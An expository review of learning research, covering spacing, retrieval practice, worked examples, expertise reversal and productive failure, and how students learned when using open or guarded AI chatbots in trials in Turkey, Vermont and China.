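Spacing, which means spreading study of the same thing over several sessions, is one of the most thoroughly studied effects in psychology. In *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) found 317 experiments on recalling words and other verbal material alone. The Bjorks' theory attributes the benefit of spacing to the forgetting between sessions.

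Interleaving means mixing different kinds of problems, as in the experiment with the volumes of solids. Someone who does two problems of the same kind in a row can keep the method in mind, but someone who does other problems in between has to recall it again, which Bjork and Bjork compare to reloading it.

In an experiment by Shea and Morgan, people practised knocking down small barriers in three different patterns. Some practised one pattern at a time and others practised all three in random order. Ten days later, on a test in random order, the people who had practised one pattern at a time seemed to have learned almost nothing. But when the test used one pattern at a time, the two groups did about equally well. The same practice can look useless or effective depending on the test, and exams usually mix topics more than homework sheets do.

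Not every difficulty helps learning. Illegible notes, for example, make studying harder without teaching more. The Bjorks have sometimes regretted the phrase "desirable difficulties" because it may lead teachers to think that making any lesson harder improves it. Robert Bjork insists that the learner must know enough to succeed, though the Bjorks allow that recalling something relevant to build on may be enough.

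An adult who knows that 1/2 equals 4/8 but has forgotten the rule for subtracting fractions might work out the first step of (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, or get close. Someone who never learned that one fraction can be written in several ways could spend an hour on the problem and learn nothing. Sweller and the Bjorks would show the second person a solution. A teacher or an assistant therefore has to find out what the learner already knows before deciding whether to hold an answer back. The Bjorks approve of schedules that base the difficulty of the next task on how well the learner has done so far.

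### How far the evidence reaches

Research on the testing effect mainly used word lists, as McDaniel, Roediger and McDermott acknowledge in *Generalizing test-enhanced learning from the laboratory to the classroom*. They summarise three experiments that extend the effect to material closer to what students study, such as brief articles. Karpicke and Roediger (2007) make a sweeping claim in their title, *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention*, but their participants learned lists of words.

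The parts of a mathematics or programming exercise are more tightly connected than the facts in the sea otter passage. A student can remember that sea otters eat shellfish without remembering anything else in the passage, but each line of an algebra solution depends on the one before. Researchers disagree about whether retrieval practice keeps its advantage with such material. The final tests in the experiments with sea otters and rhyming pairs also measured only memory of what people had studied, whereas a student learning a method needs to use it on new problems.

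Self-testing can also help less when learners fail to recall much of the material. If a learner recalls only a fifth of a passage and gets no correction, self-testing reviews only that fifth, while rereading covers the whole passage. Roediger and Karpicke suspected that tests help most when they come soon after study and people do fairly well on them.

Wrong answers can still help people learn if they are corrected. The Bjorks cite experiments in which people took tests they were certain to get wrong, and still learned more from studying the answers afterwards. Whether beginners should attempt whole problems before seeing a solution is a separate dispute. A chat assistant is well suited to correcting attempts because it can respond within seconds, while a textbook often has only the final answer at the back.

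Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, pooled the research and found that initial tests helped more when people had to recall the material than when they only had to recognise it. A student who asks an assistant for a multiple-choice quiz will probably gain less from it than from explaining the topic from memory. Rowland sees this as support for the idea that effort helps, but that doesn't fit easily with the finding that harder generation tasks gave no extra gain. Perhaps recall helps more because the learner has to supply the whole answer.

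Attempting a problem also shows learners what they don't know, an indirect benefit that Roediger and Karpicke's review distinguishes from the direct effect of retrieval on memory. A student who finds a common denominator and then gets stuck can ask the assistant about the next step. If they had asked for the full solution at the start, they might never have found out which step they were missing.

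As evidence from real teaching, the Bjorks cite the law school at Florida International University, which rebuilt its courses around desirable difficulties. Its students had ranked about fifth among Florida law schools on the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, but later ranked first in seven of ten exams. Their entry scores would not have predicted this. The Bjorks call the result inspiring but admit they may be too optimistic in generalising from it. I would be cautious too, because rebuilding a school's teaching changes many things at once, so the exam results can't show how much of the improvement came from retrieval.

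### What this predicts about ready answers

Suppose two adults who half remember how to subtract fractions practise for twenty minutes with the same assistant. One tries each problem and then checks the attempt against the assistant's solution, while the other asks for the solution first and reads it.

The adult who asks first will finish more problems and make fewer mistakes. On an unassisted test a few minutes later, the two may do about equally well, or the one who asked first may do better, because every solution is still fresh. The Bjorks, Roediger and Karpicke would expect the adult who tried first to do better a week later, because each attempt involved recalling part of the method, while the adult who got the solution first didn't need to recall anything.

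The lead should be largest on problems that both adults could have solved, or nearly solved, without help. If neither could have started a problem, attempting it would have given them little to retrieve, and the one who read solutions instead may do better.

An experiment that tests people only once, right after practice, could therefore miss most of the harm that ready answers do. But Liu and colleagues found a gap within minutes, which the research on retrieval doesn't fully explain. Roediger and Karpicke compared students who recalled a passage with students who read it carefully many times, whereas someone who copies an answer from the assistant may not have read any of the steps. The generation effect may also have contributed, since Slamecka and Graf found it on tests given right after practice.

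The memory research gives only a rough idea of how much learning students should lose when a tutor hands over answers. Generating an answer beats reading it by an average of about 0.4 SD, mostly for items that people already knew. Worked examples in mathematics produced a similar average gain, but for methods that people were still learning or practising.

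## When each view is right: the complexity of the material and what the learner already knows

Several researchers think that the two sides disagree because they tested different material on different learners, and that the same full solution can help one learner and hold back another.

### The assistance dilemma

Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University design tutoring software that follows a pupil's work step by step and can offer help at any point. In 2007 they called the problem of deciding when it should help the "assistance dilemma".

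*Assistance dilemma*, a short statement from the LearnLab research centre, describes the trade-off between giving learners more help and giving them less. With little help, learners have to build knowledge for themselves, but they may flounder, get frustrated and waste time. With a lot of help, they receive information they would never have come up with, but they may pay less attention and form no lasting memory of it. LearnLab calls the dilemma "a central battleground of the education wars" and doubts that anybody will end it by working out which side is right.

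Koedinger and Aleven would rather treat help as something to measure. A designer would list the ways help can vary, such as how much of the solution a hint gives away, and then look for the best setting for the lesson's goal and what the student already knows. This is a stronger position than "it depends", because any particular setting could turn out to be wrong. But it doesn't tell a designer which settings to try first. That requires some idea of why help stops being useful, and Sweller, Slava Kalyuga and Ouhao Chen have proposed one.

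### Counting what a learner has to hold in mind

Their idea rests on element interactivity, which is how many parts of a task a learner has to hold in mind at once because the parts depend on one another. These parts, or elements, can be symbols, concepts or procedures. Someone can learn that Cu stands for copper without thinking about the symbol for iron, so learning all the symbols in the periodic table has low element interactivity, even though the length of the list makes it hard.

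The equation x + 5 = 8 is much shorter and has higher element interactivity. A beginner has to hold five symbols in mind and also see that 5 has been added to x, that subtracting 5 removes it, that the other side needs the same subtraction, and that doing this to both sides solves the problem. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller count about nine elements. Someone who has solved hundreds of such equations recalls this one as a familiar pattern, which counts as a single element.

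The same kind of count works for (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Take an adult who can still multiply fractions but has forgotten common denominators. The subtraction contains four numbers and a minus sign, which makes five elements. The adult then has to grasp six more things:

- 8 and 2 are different, and this prevents a direct subtraction.
- 2 goes into 8 four times.
- They have to multiply both the top and the bottom of 1/2 by 4.
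- Doing so leaves the value of 1/2 unchanged.
- They subtract only the tops.
- The bottom stays 8.

They also have to remember to multiply by 5/6 next and that the result may need simplifying, which brings the total to thirteen elements. An adult who knows common denominators does the whole subtraction in one step and gets 3/8, so eleven of those elements become one and the total falls to three.

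Suppose both adults now read the same solution: 1/2 = 4/8, then 7/8 − 4/8 = 3/8, then 3/8 × 5/6 = 15/48 = 5/16. For the adult who has forgotten common denominators, the first line shows which step to take, so they can spend their attention on why 1/2 and 4/8 are equal. The other adult learns nothing from that line. They may even have to do extra work, because they would have cancelled the 3 with the 6 before multiplying and now have to check that going through 15/48 gives the same answer. Sweller and his colleagues call this the redundancy effect, in which reading unneeded information uses up working memory. The Bjorks would add that this adult has lost a chance to recall the method.

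The multiplication line is redundant for both of them, since even the first adult still remembers how to multiply fractions. A person can be a beginner on one line of a solution and fluent on the next, so help with a single step may be enough.

### Two opposite results from the same children

Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015), in *The Worked Example Effect, the Generation Effect, and Element Interactivity*, looked for both effects in one group of children. They had noticed that the usual explanations of the generation effect fail for worked examples. If people remember what they produce because producing it takes effort, or because it resembles the test, then solving problems should teach more than studying solutions, but for beginners it doesn't. Cognitive load theory can explain the worked example effect, but a lighter load doesn't explain why people remember a word such as "fast" better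 after producing it than after reading it.

Forty-one ten-year-olds at a primary school in Chengdu, China, took part, and 33 completed everything. The children spent ten minutes with a booklet of eleven formulae for area, perimeter and surface area. Half then reread the formulae for ten minutes, while the other half saw only the names and shapes and had to write the formulae from memory. Everyone then wrote down as many formulae as they could on a blank page. The researchers gave this task an element count of one, because a child who forgets one letter of a formula can still remember the rest.

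Four hours later, the researchers randomly regrouped the same children and had them find the area of a shape made from a rhombus and a trapezium, with the dividing line missing. The researchers counted about 20 elements in the task: the four sides of each figure, the two areas to find, nine symbols and operations in the formulae, and the final addition. Half the children solved four problems alone. The others studied solutions to the first and third problems and solved the second and fourth.

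Children who had written out the formulae recalled about 13 percentage points more than children who had reread them (0.96 SD). On the shapes, children who had studied solutions scored about 13 points higher than children who had solved everything alone (0.65 SD). Within a single day, giving children the answer lowered their scores on the formulae and raised them on the shapes.

The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 36 thirteen-year-olds who had already learned the area and perimeter formulae and studied such shapes about a year before. They estimated that a combined shape now involved three elements, because these pupils could treat the area of a rhombus or a trapezium as one unit. This time the pupils who got less help did better on both tasks than those given worked examples.

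These experiments were small, with around 17 children in each group, and everyone took the tests within minutes. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller also had no separate measure of cognitive load, partly because they doubted that children this young could rate their own mental effort. The two tasks differ in more than complexity, since one test asked for recall and the other for problem solving. The benefit of writing out formulae probably isn't just that the children practised what the test asked for, because solving shape problems was also practice for its test, and the ten-year-olds who did that scored lower than those who read solutions.

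### The same comparison a week later

Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016), in *Relations Between the Worked Example and Generation Effects*, repeated the comparison with trigonometry and added a test a week later. Of the students they included, 44 were about sixteen and had never studied the subject, and 50 were about seventeen and had studied it the previous semester. First they learned ten formulae, such as the one for sin(A + B). Then they used the formulae to simplify expressions, a task for which the researchers counted about 71 elements for a beginner. These are the average scores after a week:

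| | Formulae: reread them | Formulae: wrote them out | Problems: studied solutions to half | Problems: solved all alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to trigonometry | 45% | 66% | 20% | 12% |
| Had already studied it | 88% | 96% | 76% | 84% |

Beginners did better with less help on the formulae but more help on the problems, while students who knew the subject did better with less help on both. For beginners, the benefit of less help on the formulae appeared only after a week. Right after practice, those who had reread the formulae scored 70% and those who had written them out scored 71%. This fits the paper's tally of earlier research, in which the generation effect appeared in 35 of 38 delayed comparisons but only 19 of 26 immediate ones.

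The beginners who studied solutions still seemed to be ahead after a week, so the gain from explicit teaching isn't necessarily short-lived. The evidence is thin, though, because each group had only 17 students and the gap between 20% and 12% just missed statistical significance (p = .06). Both scores are also very low. Studying two solved examples in ten minutes had roughly doubled beginners' scores straight afterwards, from 11% to 22%, but they still hadn't really learned to simplify trigonometric expressions. For the older students, the problem test was unreliable, with internal consistency so low that the researchers themselves ask for replications.

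### Expertise reversal

A difference between ten-year-olds and thirteen-year-olds could come from what they know or from their age. Kalyuga and colleagues had already avoided this problem by training the same people. *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, a review by Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller that links the finding to element interactivity, describes this series of studies of apprentices in technical trades. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples on writing switching equations for relay circuits than from exploring the task for themselves. After further training, they learned more from exploring.

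Expertise reversal means that help that benefits beginners stops helping people who know more, or even harms them. It also occurs outside mathematics and engineering. Readers who knew little about Shakespeare did better when modern English explanations were next to the lines, while experts did better with the explanations in separate notes. Students who kept learning journals wrote better with prompts early in the semester, but by the end the students without prompts were ahead.

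The most complete evidence is a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary for teachers, they pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support than with little (d = 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with little support (d = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average knowledgeable learner who got a lot of support did worse than about two-thirds of similar learners who got little.

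The effect was strongest in higher education, where people are most likely to study with a general chat assistant, and smaller in languages and the humanities. Few studies cover primary schools. "Support" in this research includes many kinds of help, such as explanations and prompts, so −0.428 doesn't measure the effect of reading a full solution alone. There is also no sharp line between low and high prior knowledge, as Learning and the Brain points out.

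The two figures are nearly the same size, so if half of a class are beginners and half know the topic well, giving everyone strong support could produce an average effect close to zero, even though it changed what nearly every student learned. A trial of an AI tutor that reported only the average would miss these effects.

### Does self-testing stop working on complex material?

If element interactivity explains the generation effect, it should also explain the testing effect. In *Not New, but Nearly Forgotten*, van Gog and Sweller (2015) argue that the benefit of self-testing shrinks as material gets more complex, and may disappear when complexity is very high. The title refers to old evidence. In his notes on the paper, Matuschak mentions studies by Kühn in 1914 and Gates in 1917 that found a smaller testing effect, or none, with more connected material.

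Recent experiments compare people who study a worked example and then solve a similar problem with people who study a second example instead. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) collects several of them. In two experiments, primary pupils learning to read a bus timetable did better after studying only examples. In a third, which tested learners a week later, this advantage disappeared, and Matuschak notes a slight lead for self-testing that was not statistically significant. When people learned to find faults in electrical circuits, those who had studied only examples did better on a delayed test.

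Chen and colleagues explain these results by how many times a learner needs to go through the material. People understand only part of a complex solution the first time, so a second example teaches them more than attempting a problem. A simple fact can be fully understood in one reading, so reading it again adds little.

Karpicke and William Aue rejected the claim in the same year. They objected that van Gog and Sweller never define element interactivity in a measurable way, and so sort earlier studies into simple and complex inconsistently. None of the experiments with worked examples had varied element interactivity while keeping everything else the same. Van Gog and Sweller had also left out studies in which self-testing helped with complex material.

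Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-testing. Karpicke's students wrote down what they had read, whereas people in most worked-example experiments had to apply a method to new numbers after seeing it once. But recall doesn't always help. *Testing After Worked Example Study Does Not Enhance Delayed Problem-Solving Performance* reports an experiment with 120 people in which some recalled the example itself, and this didn't improve their later problem solving either. A second experiment, with 124 people, also found no benefit from solving the same problem again instead of restudying it.

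The one exception was that people who took the final test both immediately and after a delay did better than people who took only the delayed one. The researchers suspect that self-testing begins to help once a learner has built up enough of a schema. If so, van Gog and Sweller's results apply to the first minutes with a new method, and the research on retrieval applies after that. A learner who has barely followed one solution probably needs to see a second one before a quiz.

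### Can anyone count the elements in advance?

Karpicke and Aue's complaint about measurement is the most serious problem for this account, and the counts that Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller have published support it. They counted a chemical symbol as one element in 2015 and as two, the symbol and its name, in 2016. They counted about nine elements in x + 5 = 8 and at least twelve in ax = b, partly because they included the goal, "solve for x", in only one of the counts. Another person could easily count nine or twenty elements in the fraction problem above. Such differences hardly matter when comparing one element with twenty, but they matter a great deal for ordinary homework, which often falls somewhere in between.

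The large counts have another problem. Elements interact only if the learner has to hold them in mind at the same time, but the total of 71 for trigonometry adds up the elements of several successive lines. Nobody could hold 71 new things in mind, even with a worked example. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller also admit that some mental work, such as drawing inferences and ignoring irrelevant information, is hard to express as elements. Much of what a student does with a history source or an essay question is work of this kind.

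Counts also depend on what the learner knows, which researchers have to guess. The thirteen-year-olds got a count of three because they had studied the topic a year earlier. If worked examples had helped them after all, the researchers could have said the students had forgotten it. Even so, Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller stated their predictions in advance, and the results mostly matched them in two subjects. But those predictions seem to depend mostly on the learner's knowledge, which a teacher can check without counting anything. Asking an adult to write 1/2 as eighths takes a few seconds and shows whether they have thirteen elements to handle or three.

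### Attempt first or explanation first?

The comparisons so far have been between learners who got a solution and learners who didn't. A tutor can also let someone try, fail, and then see the solution. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, uses the term "productive failure" for a carefully designed version of this. In one of his lessons, pupils see how many goals several footballers scored in each of many seasons and try to invent a measure of who is most consistent. They haven't learned about standard deviation yet, and they nearly always fail to come up with it. The teacher then compares their inventions with the standard formula and explains why the formula works.

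Kapur agrees that pupils need the explanation, but he thinks they understand it better after attempting the problem, because they have used what they already know and found where it falls short. He and Tanmay Sinha pooled 53 studies in 2021 and found that solving problems before instruction had an average advantage of 0.36 SD over the reverse order. The advantage was larger in lessons that followed his design closely.

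Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller got the opposite result. In their two randomised experiments, published in 2020, 64 and 71 Australian Year 5 pupils learned about the energy efficiency of light bulbs. Those who heard the explanation first did better on problems like the ones in the lesson. In the second experiment, which used more complex material, they also did better on unfamiliar problems. Cognitive load theory predicts this, since a later explanation doesn't make up for the effort a beginner has already spent searching.

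The results conflict less than the theories do. Ashman's pupils were about ten, and Sinha and Kapur's own analysis favours instruction first for pupils in roughly the second to fifth years of school. Older pupils may know more that they can use when they attempt a problem before being taught. The kind of problem probably matters as well. Pupils can try many partly sensible ways to measure a footballer's consistency, each of which gives the teacher something to discuss, but a pupil who has forgotten the one usual method for subtracting fractions may have nothing to try.

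Even a wrong attempt at fractions can be useful, though. An adult who gets 6/6 for 7/8 − 1/2 may notice that taking away a half seems to have made the number bigger, and then has a reason to care about common denominators before reading about them. But an adult who doesn't know enough to notice has only practised the mistake, unless a tutor points it out.

Kapur's average may not apply to an assistant that prints a solution after a failed attempt, because his teachers build the explanation around what the pupils tried. People learned less when they attempted a problem and then just read a worked example than when they read the example first. An assistant could build its explanation the way Kapur's teachers do, but only if the learner shows it the attempt.

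The table below gives predictions for a later unassisted test, assuming that the solution includes its steps and the learner reads them. The evidence is fairly consistent for the rows on facts and on a method the learner already knows. Kapur and Sweller still disagree about the remaining row, on a method that is new to the learner.

| Material | Learner | Answer before an attempt | Answer after an attempt |
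|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, such as formulae or vocabulary | Has met them once or twice | Looks fine the same day, weaker a week later | Better, because the learner practises recall and can correct mistakes |
| Separate facts | Knows them well | Adds almost nothing | Slightly better, mainly if some time has passed since the last practice |
| A method with connected steps | Lacks an important step | Better for most beginners, if they then solve a similar problem alone | Often a wasted search; may deepen understanding for older learners if the explanation takes up their attempt |
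| A method with connected steps | Knows the steps | Redundant, and can leave them worse off than solving it alone | Better, because the attempt is the practice and the solution catches slips |

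## What learners do when full answers are available on request

Every prediction in that table assumes that the learner reads the solution. Neither Sweller's theory nor the Bjorks' predicts how many students will read the steps and how many will copy the last line, so they could accept every prediction and still expect different things from a class with a chat assistant. Designers of tutoring software faced this problem long before ChatGPT, when they had to decide what a program should do for a pupil who was completely stuck.

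### The last hint

In the Cognitive Tutor, one of the step-by-step programs from Koedinger's group, a pupil who is stuck can ask for a series of hints. In a geometry lesson, the first hint might point to a rule, such as that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Later hints explain how to apply the rule, and the last one nearly gives the answer by telling the pupil to enter 180 − 90 − 35. Designers call this the bottom-out hint and include it so that no pupil stays stuck permanently.

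In *Limitations of Student Control* (2000), Aleven and Koedinger examined how high-school pupils used these hints. On more than four-fifths of the steps where pupils asked for help, they clicked through to the last hint, usually too fast to have read the earlier ones. Aleven and Koedinger later called this help abuse. Many pupils also kept guessing when a hint would have helped.

They then worked with Bruce McLaren and Ido Roll to write rules for sensible help-seeking, and compared the logs with those rules. Nearly three-quarters of the pupils' actions broke a rule, most often through help abuse. Pupils who broke more rules learned less, even after accounting for what they knew at the start.

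Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and colleagues (2004) observed 70 middle-school pupils using tutoring software in class. Some pupils clicked straight through the hints or entered one number after another until the program accepted one, which the researchers called "gaming the system". This took up only about 3% of class time, far less than chatting or doing nothing, but it was associated with a larger loss of learning than any other off-task behaviour. Pupils who frequently gamed the system scored well below pupils who started with the same knowledge and never did. Baker's group later found that gaming did harm mainly when pupils used it on steps they hadn't yet learned.

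Both groups of researchers counted a rush to the last hint as misuse, whatever the pupil did next. But a pupil who skips vague hints to reach a concrete one may want an example to study. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) tested this idea in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, using logs from a geometry tutor. The logs recorded only the time between actions, so a pupil who paused after the last hint could have been thinking about it or already working on the next step. Shih and colleagues estimated how long each pupil normally needed for a step and counted the rest of the pause as time spent on the hint.

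Pupils who spent longer thinking about the last hint learned more. They seem to have treated it as a worked example, much like the physics students who explained solutions to themselves. Some pupils who clicked for the hint were abusing the help while others were studying, and only the length of the pause distinguished them, so a count of requests for answers will exaggerate how many learners are wasting them. The data came from a small number of pupils, and those who pause may be more careful in general, so this isn't proof that pausing caused the learning.

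Pupils using the Cognitive Tutor had to click through several screens of hints to reach the last one, which gave them the answer to a single step, whereas an open chatbot gives the whole solution at once.

### Practice with GPT-4 in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known trial of open chatbots in schools, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025). The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classes at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered around 15% of the semester's syllabus. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic from earlier lessons and solved examples on the board. The students then practised, and finally they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely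 resembled a practice problem. Practice and exam marks both counted towards students' grades, so students could gain marks by copying right answers during practice.

The researchers gave whole classes one of three kinds of practice. One set of classes practised with textbooks and notes, a second also had an open chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a guarded tutor built on the same model. The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, which made those classes comparable. It had not done this for the honours classes, so the main analysis left them out.

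The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* prints the instructions for both chatbots. The open chatbot was given the text of the problem and told to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. The guarded tutor's instructions were much more detailed. For one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Teachers supplied the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, the steps leading to it, and a note that some students would take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. The tutor had to ask students to show their work before helping, start with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution. If a student typed in only the right answer, it had to ask for an explanation.

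These are the average marks out of 100, adjusted for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions:

| | Practice, with any help present | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guarded tutor | 65 | 32 |

The open chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice marks by 127% and made no measurable difference on the exam.

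The 17% gap is a little over five marks, or about 0.2 SD. The open-chatbot students scored lower in every analysis, but the size of the gap varies. A simple comparison of the two groups, which the researchers had planned in advance, gives 3.5 marks, and including students who skipped the background survey widens the gap to about seven.

The students who used the chatbot fell behind within 90 minutes. Rereading usually looks effective on a test given straight afterwards, and these students had just seen solutions to nearly identical problems, so the exam should have favored the chatbot. The researchers gave no later test. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, also points out that the trial covered one school and one subject, at a time when chatbots were still new to students.

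### What the students typed

The researchers kept every message. In the first session, 38% of students' opening messages to the open chatbot were the text of the problem, which the chatbot already had, and 29% were some version of "what is the answer?". Only 8% asked for help in solving the problem. This changed little with practice. In the fourth session, 36% were requests for the answer and 26% were the text of the problem.

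Students with the guarded tutor also began by pasting problems. By the fourth session, their most common opening message was their own answer for the tutor to check (24%), followed by a request for help solving the problem (22%). They sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with the tool than students with the open chatbot. They may simply have learned that the tutor would not give them the answer.

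Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the open chatbot as a "crutch". The students' messages alone can't establish that, for the reason Shih gave. A student who types "what is the answer?" and then works through the reply line by line leaves the same chat record as one who copies the result.

The chatbot's mistakes suggest that students copied its answers without reading the solutions. When the researchers asked the open chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies, and a right method with wrong arithmetic in 8%. A student who reads a solution has a fair chance of noticing that 7 × 8 has become 54, but is much less likely to notice a wrong method in a topic they are still learning. So if students had been reading the solutions, arithmetic slips should have lowered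 their practice marks less than wrong methods did. Both lowered marks by about the same amount.

### Did GPT-4's errors do the harm?

A tutor that is wrong half the time might lower exam marks by teaching mistakes. Bastani and colleagues tested this by checking whether exam marks dropped most on problems where the chatbot usually got the matching practice problem wrong. Faulty methods badly hurt practice marks, but the researchers found no sign that they carried over to the exam.

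That makes bad teaching an unlikely main cause, but the chatbot's errors may still have contributed. The same analysis estimates that a chatbot with no errors would have lowered exam marks by 3.5, with enough uncertainty that the true figure could be zero. Arithmetic errors were also associated with slightly lower exam marks, though the link was weak enough that it could be chance. In about half of cases, students had no correct worked example to learn from. The trial therefore compared practising from books with having access to an unreliable chatbot, and it leaves open how much harm a reliable one would have done.

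In 2023, half the answers students copied were wrong. Current models' solutions are rarely wrong, so a student who reads them should learn more. But copying also gets more answers right than it did then, so more students may do it.

The trial also can't show whether the guarded tutor's withholding of answers mattered more than its access to the correct solution and a list of common mistakes. A chatbot that had the correct solutions and was allowed to reveal them would have shown this, but none of the classes had one.

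Bastani and colleagues found no clear difference in how full answers affected the exam results of students with above-average and below-average grades, although expertise reversal suggests that full answers should hurt strong students more. However, overall grades are a rough guide to what someone knows about one topic, and all the students had just watched a teacher solve examples of it, so none were novices without any method to try.

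### When free use of ChatGPT helped

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates who could get full answers from AI on request learned more than those without AI. Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, economists at Middlebury College in Vermont, ran the experiment at the college in spring 2025 with 211 students. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Everyone got a short introductory text and could search the web. Half the students, chosen at random, could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account open in a browser tab. Nobody told them how to use it.

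All the students then took a short test without any resources. A week later they returned, took a surprise second test, and wrote another essay on the same topic without AI.

Students with access to AI scored about 7 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the first test, where students without access got 56% right. A week later, the group with access was still 4 points (0.21 SD) ahead, and independent graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 SD better. Only about 70% of those with access used it, so the gain for actual users was probably larger.

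Both gains are uncertain. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and the gain on that test shrinks to 0.15 SD when Contractor and Reyes exclude those who admitted it. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but a gap of that size could arise by chance about 7% of the time.

A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the users by what they had asked ChatGPT to do. The table shows how each group did compared with the whole group without AI, in SD:

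| What they used ChatGPT for | Share of users | Essay written with AI | Test the same day | Test a week later | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and similar help | 61% | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both explanations and writing | 27% | +0.89 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Writing the essay for them | 9% | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. There were only six or seven of them, though, and their negative scores in the second session could easily be due to chance. The larger groups are more informative. Students who mixed explanations with some ghostwriting did about as well a week later as those who used only explanations, so delegating part of a task doesn't seem to remove the benefit of having the rest explained.

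Students also sorted themselves into these groups. Those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic, and would perhaps have done well with Wikipedia alone. The few who delegated everything spent about a third less of their time reading and searching than those who asked for explanations. Only the comparison between all students with AI and all students without it was randomized.

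Other comparisons of this sort have similar results and the same weakness. Contractor and Reyes report that in the fractions experiments of Liu and colleagues, people who asked the assistant for hints scored 0.29 SD higher on the unassisted problems than people who asked for answers, but people who want only a hint probably know more about fractions to begin with.

The Vermont and Turkish students had different tasks, so it is too simple to say that the Vermont students studied and the Turkish students copied. The Turkish students had already been taught the method and needed to practice it, and the chatbot could do that practice for them. The Vermont students knew almost nothing about their topic and needed information, which ChatGPT is good at providing. Getting an essay from ChatGPT still left them with facts to learn for the test, where each right answer earned a ticket in a lottery for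 $100 prizes. In the Turkish classes, a copied answer earned marks directly.

This is roughly what the research on novices predicts, though neither group had quite the ready answers that the theory describes. Half the solutions the Turkish students received were wrong, and most of the Vermont students asked ChatGPT for explanations.

### Homework in a Chinese county

Both experiments lasted at most a few sessions, and the researchers chose the tasks. To see what students do on their own over a longer period, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China for up to 30 months. The local education bureau supplied their monthly exam marks, their weekly homework marks, and the times they opened and submitted each assignment. In June 2025 the bureau asked students when they had first used generative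 AI. Around 80% had used it by then, up from almost none in 2022. Most used general chat apps such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

Because these students were not assigned to use AI, Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in each user's marks after the first month of use with the change over the same months among students who never used it. This method, difference-in-differences, works if the two groups' marks would have moved in parallel without AI. Their marks did move in parallel before anyone started using it, and their exam marks differed by only about 0.2%.

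Six to ten months after students began using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Their marks on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Both percentages are relative to the average mark of students not using AI, so if that average were 70, a 20% fall would be 14 marks.

The loss on monthly exams built up over about six months. On the entrance exams for high school and university, which cover several years of work, it took about two years to reach its full size. Students who had used AI for two years or more scored 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the university one. Both estimates are weaker than those for monthly exams, because the researchers had only one or two entrance marks per student. In the county, losses also rose steeply with use. Students who said they used AI for less than an hour a week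 lost about 5% on the monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost about 30%.

The average loss on monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations (SD). That figure looks very large partly because Strömberg and colleagues average each student's marks over seven to nine subjects, which evens out good and bad results and narrows the spread between students. In mathematics alone the loss is 22%, or 0.84 SD.

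The researchers describe the loss in the Chinese study as similar in size to the one in Turkey. The percentages are similar, at 22% in China and 17% in Turkey, but in standard deviations the Chinese loss is about four times as large. The Turkish exam was hard, with an average of 32 marks out of 100 and a wide spread. The low average made a small gap in marks a large percentage, and the wide spread made it small in standard deviations.

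Even 0.84 SD is hard to accept as it stands, since Kraft's figure for a whole year of school is less than half as large. Monthly exams mainly test what students have just been taught, so someone who has learned little for a month can do very badly on them without forgetting earlier years. That doesn't explain the eventual losses of 1.3 and 1.5 SD on the entrance exams.

Something else may have changed when students started using AI. Strömberg and colleagues considered illness, loss of interest and time pressure, and found that only five students in the whole sample lost more than 20% over six months without using AI. But this doesn't rule out a change that tends to come with AI use, such as getting a first smartphone, which would also bring games and videos. The dates also come from students' memories, though teachers asked them to check when they had registered for the apps. The direction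 of the effect is more credible than its size.

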